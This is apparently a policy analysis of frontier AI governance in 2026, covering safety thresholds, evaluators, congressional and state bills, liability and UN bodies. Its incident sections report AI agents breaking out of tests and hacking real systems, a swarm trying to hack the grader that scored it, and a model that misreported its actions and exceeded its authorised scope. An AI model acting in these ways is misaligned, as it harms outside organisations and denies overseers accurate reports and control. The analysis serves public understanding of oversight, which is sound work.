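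Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. The higher one concerns help with developing new weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because its staff could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the lower threshold. The safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the weights and classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

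By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. By the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as Amodei put it (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A framework should work roughly like this, by delaying a release when safeguards lag behind a model's abilities.

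The company can also move the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the higher biological threshold and to the threshold for automated AI research. Such changes can be justified, since an early definition of a dangerous ability may turn out to be vague or wrong. But the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and earns money if the model passes. The Federation of American Scientists objected to a similar arrangement at the NSA, even though the agency's director has no product to sell.

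Companies have also weakened their promises about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers don't, arguing that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California's law requires a company to publish any material change to its safety plan, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but doesn't give the state power to block the change.

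### Models that broke out of their tests

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened before any decision about release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI noticed only then that its models had for months been trained with access to what was in effect a shared message board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

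The attack did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He describes this as a personal fear and gives no calculation to support it.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, which came to light while staff were collecting material for METR.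 Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for the evaluation in which it invented an accomplice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

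Johnson reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped test environments over the summer. By 30 September the Senate had held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president described patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

These cases expose a flaw in the frameworks' design. A model is least restrained during testing, when the company still knows little about it. The company runs the tests to decide which safeguards the model needs, and for hacking tests it normally switches off the existing ones.

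### The September slowdown

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

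OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too, all within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

The clearest sign of restraint came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions truthfully, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But it launched three other models in September, according to Gangwar (2026),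 in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Anthropic's own slowdown measures came later, on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table shows what the two companies have done and how long each measure lasts.

| Measure | Duration | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
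| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Open-ended | Under way since October |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training (the first, largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Waiting, with a possible extension |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | No date |
| Anthropic keeps each model that advances the frontier out of research on more capable successors | First 14 days after training | An experiment |
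| Anthropic moves technical staff to safety and security | Indefinite for the first few dozen | More than 100 others on the way |

The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. For a company that trained a leading model every four months, 14 days would be about an eighth of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three quarters of it.

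Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a point of no return, the 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Six is Häggström's own assumption, but at 14 days each, more generations would still add little time.

The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident prompted the delay. But METR had found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would need only six more to get to where it would have been without AI's help, and Anthropic has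 not stopped all work. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI's restraint led to a delay of about a month. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, the company reports that the replacement took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which is worryingly similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product reduce these omissions. The system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also records more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, which makes its better scores harder to interpret.

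### Outside checks

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in two stages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up in tests, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if both judgements were wrong.

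The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is much less reassuring than the word "low" implies, because a safety case that depends on models being weak will no longer hold as they improve.

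The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. For the second stage, METR had far more access, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thinks the models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the part of the framework that should have triggered action failed to do so.

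Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from 15 October, set the terms for the closer access that Amodei had promised. Six METR employees get access like that of Anthropic's own staff, which the company compares to having bank examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson reports that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also have people inside the company. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

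OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Redaction is defensible when a report would help thieves or terrorists, but dangerous when it hides the evidence for a conclusion. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material is therefore an important protection. The assessors can embarrass a company but cannot order it to stop, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Because METR now works inside both firms, it can compare them better than anyone else, but it also depends on both for continued access.

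The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has independent experts grade the companies' plans. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, the highest grade awarded. None of the eight companies scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as humans. The institute has a cause to promote, and the grades predate the autumn's changes, but METR, which had much better access, later reached broadly similar findings.

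### How well self-regulation held up

Speed is the best argument for letting companies police themselves, and the GPT-6.1 case supports it. OpenAI cancelled a major product because of two internal tests. The federal preview focuses on hacking and might have missed the problem. Companies also have records that no regulator holds, such as Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, and staff who know how to search them.

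Amodei adds that good safety practices spread between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI adopted embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account of a "race to the top", although both companies had by then signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators.

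Inside knowledge helped the companies less in detecting problems. OpenAI missed its models' message board for months, Anthropic's first search overlooked a break-in, and a government institute discovered Mythos 5's misconduct. Outsiders or accidents played a part in exposing all three.

Competition has visibly weakened the companies' promises. Anthropic would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if the law imposed it on every company, but commits to only 14 days on its own. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead on safety is also racing towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both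 races.

The money involved makes it harder to take the companies' word. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, and the shares rose about 7 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous, which weakens the excuse that competition forbids any delay. However, one day's trading cannot show how they would react to a year-long pause.

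People outside the companies have the least protection. Hugging Face never agreed to be a target for OpenAI's agents. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had broken into, but a safety framework gives such victims no say in later tests and no right to compensation. They have to rely on ordinary lawsuits after the harm. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. A different executive, or the same one under more financial pressure, could legally have released it.

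Amodei largely accepts this point. He had already proposed legislation in June, and in his November essay he calls for mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders with the power to block both releases and internal training. Even a voluntary slowdown across the industry may need the state's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

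## What national institutions have been proposed, and what has held them back?

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a regulator that could block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three had much the same structure, in which a new office in the Commerce Department would set up tests of advanced models and the government could stop any that proved too dangerous.

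None of the three has become law, and people who worry about AI don't all agree that such a regulator is the answer. Some want officials to approve a model before a company trains it. Others would make companies pay for the harm they cause, or would prepare hospitals and power grids for accidents that no regulator can prevent.

### Permission in advance

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot train or release certain models until an official approves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three December proposals, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Companies have not always opposed licensing. OpenAI argued for it publicly in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

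The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a fuller version that a government could build up gradually:

1. A developer tells the regulator about a planned training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. As the risks grow, it must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, of the kind that nuclear operators already write. Eventually the regulator must approve the run.
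2. The developer meets rising standards of security against theft, with help from the intelligence services at the highest levels.
3. The largest data centres report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports, so that nobody can hide a training run.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model. The regulator then authorises its release or demands more tests and safeguards.

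A company that refused to take part could not accumulate the chips it needed for a frontier model.

The best argument for starting so early is that a company often learns what a model can do only after training it. By then a thief can copy the model, and the model can attack outsiders while its makers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Belfield adds that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the paperwork would cost them very little by comparison.

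That estimate of the workload now looks low. OpenAI alone launched three models in September 2026 and more in November, although not every launch requires a new training run at the largest scale. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for the scheme weakens if better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute, as has been happening.

The deeper difficulty is that the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model in general, but not which dangerous skills it will acquire. An official with so little information might approve everything or refuse models that would have been harmless and useful.

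### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026 Amodei proposed something closer to the regulation of cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a template. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

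Amodei had earlier supported laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Mythos's hacking ability persuaded him that it was time for binding rules. He would save stricter controls for models that are more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aeroplanes, and he thinks such models may arrive fairly soon.

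Anthropic (2026) published the procedure alongside the essay as its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the developer's strongest models, and would publish a review of the report.

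A government agency could then step in if the company had not produced the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

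Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from abusing this power, such as making it go to court for each penalty or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the danger. But under the second restriction, if a company and its evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not intervene even if government scientists knew better.

The comparison with aviation also makes the proposal sound a little stronger than it is. Aviation has a licensing system, in which the FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, a company could release a model unless the agency intervened. Even certification can fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA could still ground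 every 737 MAX in the country, and it kept them grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected the design.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a power of this kind for AI. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

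The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or its development, so an order could stop a training run. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The weak point is the word "imminent", which might not cover a model that was likely to become dangerous after another year of development.

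A compulsory test can become a formality if the testing body cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

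### Liability and insurance

A government could also leave the decision to the company and make it pay for the harm if it decides badly. In most American negligence cases, a victim has to prove that somebody was careless, which is hard when even the developer cannot explain why a model did what it did. Under strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, the victim only has to show that the activity caused the harm.

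Strict liability doesn't help with a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an ordinary accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. A court could make the company take that into account by adding $1 billion to the damages for the ordinary accident, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay such damages.

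Supporters of liability like that it doesn't require officials to understand the technology better than the company does. The company has the best information about its models, and liability gives it a reason to use that information. An insurer might also refuse to cover a developer that skipped safety tests. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American reactor operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and they would now also have to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. In return, the law limits their total liability.

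But an insurer needs some idea of how often disasters happen and what they cost. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not estimate the risk. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) sees the same uncertainty in AI. Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest terrorism losses, so even a market solution needed the state. The courts are also slow, and damages, even of $1 billion, would be useless after an AI takeover.

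Liability works best as an addition to other rules. Anthropic's framework is sensible here because a company that complied with federal safety rules could still be sued under state law.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think licensing is based on a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. An invention has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. This takes longest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, and the delay gives society time to notice and correct problems.

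Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences close to where the harm would occur. A model drafting a persuasive email has no information about whether the user plans to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. In cybersecurity, the tools attackers use to find flaws also help defenders find and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on AI risks, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and hire technical experts.

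They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. As training gets cheaper, a government would need ever more intrusive controls to enforce a licensing requirement. If everybody depended on the same few models, a single flaw could affect everybody at once, so they see competition and open-weight models as part of the defence.

Jackson proposes a similar policy for gloomier reasons. He takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to react. Jackson therefore uses "normal" to mean that we should expect regular accidents, not that AI is an ordinary technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

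Jackson proposes that a national government coordinate preparations at every level, much as the United States did with civil defence in the Cold War. Companies would limit how fast their AI agents can act, so that a faulty one could not place thousands of orders before anybody noticed. Power and water companies would keep manual controls that work without AI. Data centre operators would learn how to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others. State and local officials would find out in advance whether they have the legal authority to disconnect a data centre.

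He presents this as a way to win the AI race as well as a safety measure. In his model, a country that develops advanced AI second can overtake the leader if its losses from accidents are 5 per cent smaller. The argument depends heavily on the size of those losses. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the second country starts two years late. If the leader loses 95 a year to accidents, it gains 5 and its rival gains 9.75, so the rival catches up about four years after the leader started. If the leader loses only 50, catching up takes 42 years. Resilience is therefore a good competitive strategy if accidents cause very large losses, but a weak one if AI turns out to be mostly beneficial.

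Some of this work has begun. Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity is best known for its voluntary preview of new models. It also set up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and distribute repairs, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic's framework would go much further. It proposes the capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today, each within a week, and a reserve of spare parts for power grids and waterworks. Against biological threats, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators.

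People who favour resilience and those who favour licensing can agree on all of those measures. They disagree about whether society could survive the worst harms and correct its mistakes afterwards. Hospitals can recover from a cyberattack, although patients may die, and engineers can repair the flaw that let the attackers in. An engineered pandemic would be far harder to contain, and nobody could learn from a takeover of the kind Christiano fears. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks. Jackson deliberately leaves human extinction out of the analysis and says the paper is not an argument against prevention. Anthropic admits that plans for resilience to loss of control are much less developed than those for biological and cyber threats.

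The events of 2026 don't settle the disagreement. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage and led companies to change their behaviour, which is how learning from small accidents should work. But AI took over most of the programming at major AI companies within four years, so adoption was fast in the one industry where it speeds up the development of AI itself. Even if the rest of the economy takes decades to adopt AI, the delay may not provide much protection.

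### A dangerous model under each design

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in January and release it in June. By May the model can find unknown flaws in hospital and power-grid software and exploit them without help. The table uses Belfield's scheme for licensing and the July version of the FRONTIER Act for testing and audit.

| Design | January: before training | May: before release | July: after an attack |
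|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The regulator reviews the safety case and can refuse permission | The regulator withholds permission until the company adds safeguards | The regulator withdraws permission |
| Testing and audit | The company follows its own published framework | The verifier has 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model | The Secretary can suspend the model and fine the company if it disobeys |
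| Liability and insurance | The insurer sets a price and may insist on safety tests | The company decides, knowing what a disaster could cost it | Victims sue, and a court may award damages years later |
| Resilience | Hospitals and power companies update old software and prepare manual backups | The company shares the flaws so that operators can repair them | Operators isolate infected systems and switch to the backups |

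Only the licensing regulator could have prevented the model from existing, but in January it would have had little reason to refuse a license. The Commerce Secretary would have much better evidence in May, but the company would have hired the verifier and would already have been using the model internally for weeks. In a lawsuit, the company would probably blame the criminals who misused its product.

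Now suppose a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model with the same skills in December. No American official could recall it, and a victim might have nobody to sue. Hospitals that had repaired their software would still be better protected, so even somebody who wants strict licensing has a good reason to invest in resilience. A delay from June to December would be valuable mainly because it would give hospitals time to finish those repairs.

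### California's two attempts

California's legislature has passed a strong AI safety bill and a weak one, both written by Senator Scott Wiener, but only the weak one became law. The strong one, Senate Bill 1047 from 2024, would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut such a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state's attorney general sue.

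OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the costs, but Amodei recalls having mixed feelings about it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. These objections had some merit, but the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold.

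After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, who recommended more transparency. Wiener's new bill, Senate Bill 53, mostly required companies to publish the kind of safety framework that the leading ones already had. It contained no shutdown requirement. According to CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision after fierce opposition. CSIS finds that across the states, strict bills fail and bills that mirror existing industry practice become law.

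That pattern may be changing. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in 2026, after California and New York had dropped the requirement. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### Slow laws and missing experts

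Congress has moved quickly by its own standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the FRONTIER Act, reports that seven weeks passed between the bill's first draft and its introduction. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models and called for a committee session on the bill in September. By December the sponsors had revised the bill, but it had not become law. By then OpenAI had cancelled one frontier model and released its replacement. Under the July version, the new regulator would have had 180 days after enactment to write its main rules.

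Regulating too early also carries risks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that at Anthropic, a fixed list of safety requirements can lead the company to spend 95 per cent of the effort on rules that hardly matter, while major risks are missing from the list. A legislature may take years to change a list that a company can rewrite in a week.

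One remedy is to let a regulator update the details, but the FRONTIER Act shows how easily that can go wrong. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would let the regulator raise the compute threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The regulator is more likely to need to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability.

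Regulators also depend on the companies for much of what they know. Because California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation, their officials mostly see the developers' own assessments. An outside evaluator can only partly solve this, because the developer still controls the models and records the evaluator needs. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government assign evaluators at random in the most important cases.

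There are too few people to do this work. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The June order gave the federal personnel office two months to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, but the government struggles to compete on pay. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, when Meta was offering a few AI researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more.

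The shortage of specialists looks more manageable given how few companies develop frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Britain built a respected testing institute within about two years by recruiting from the AI companies. A government could probably hire a few hundred specialists if it was willing to pay for them.

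### Campaign money and the stock market

The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections but was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races.

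Their largest target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the Democratic primary at $21.3 million. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost. Other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI safety law is dangerous for their careers, which was presumably the aim of the spending against him.

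Yet the result is poor evidence that political spending leads to deregulation. Bores had more money supporting him than opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

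The size of the AI boom probably restrains politicians more than campaign spending does. According to Smith, technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, as investors appeared to adjust to a Democratic Congress. Other worries may have contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the prospect of regulation. But many Americans have retirement savings in these shares, and a president who wants a rising market has a strong reason to avoid alarming investors. Trump also fears losing ground to China. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he said an order like the one he postponed in May "gets in the way" of American leadership.

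### Who would control the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. In AI, the fear is that the largest companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) generally admires Amodei's thinking on risk but warns that his financial stake in Anthropic may influence his advice. Frazier argues that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies and can concentrate power, which is one of the dangers that worry Amodei. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it.

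Anthropic's proposed thresholds address part of this objection by exempting start-ups with neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a $1 billion research budget. Frazier replies that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost. A large customer or investor may expect a small company to meet the same standards anyway. The exemptions also don't prevent the covered companies from influencing the tests. To monitor this risk, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

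Politicians could capture a regulator too, by using a safety power to reward friends and punish critics, so Amodei wants explicit protection against political favouritism. The federal government's conduct in June shows why that protection matters. Trump's order of 2 June forbade agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, according to Defense One. CSIS reports that ten days later the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the result licensing in all but name.

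The administration has continued in this direction without asking for a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the government already does. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. A president who already restricts models informally may see little need for a law that would make him justify each decision in court.

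## What do existing international bodies do about AI's risks?

No national regulator can stop a developer in another country from training a dangerous model, so governments have also set up international bodies. Some assess the evidence on AI's risks, while others host talks, run joint tests or administer treaties. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping organisations and agreements on one subject with no single authority above them.

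### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres writes in his *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended a list to the Assembly. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than two.

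The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel and its sister forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026). The panel still includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members, and their terms run until February 2029.

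The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and published a preliminary report less than five months after its appointment. The report finds that reliable ways of keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess a frontier model themselves (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and says that their effect in practice is rarely measured. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a dilemma about when to act, because waiting for clear evidence of a danger may mean acting too late.

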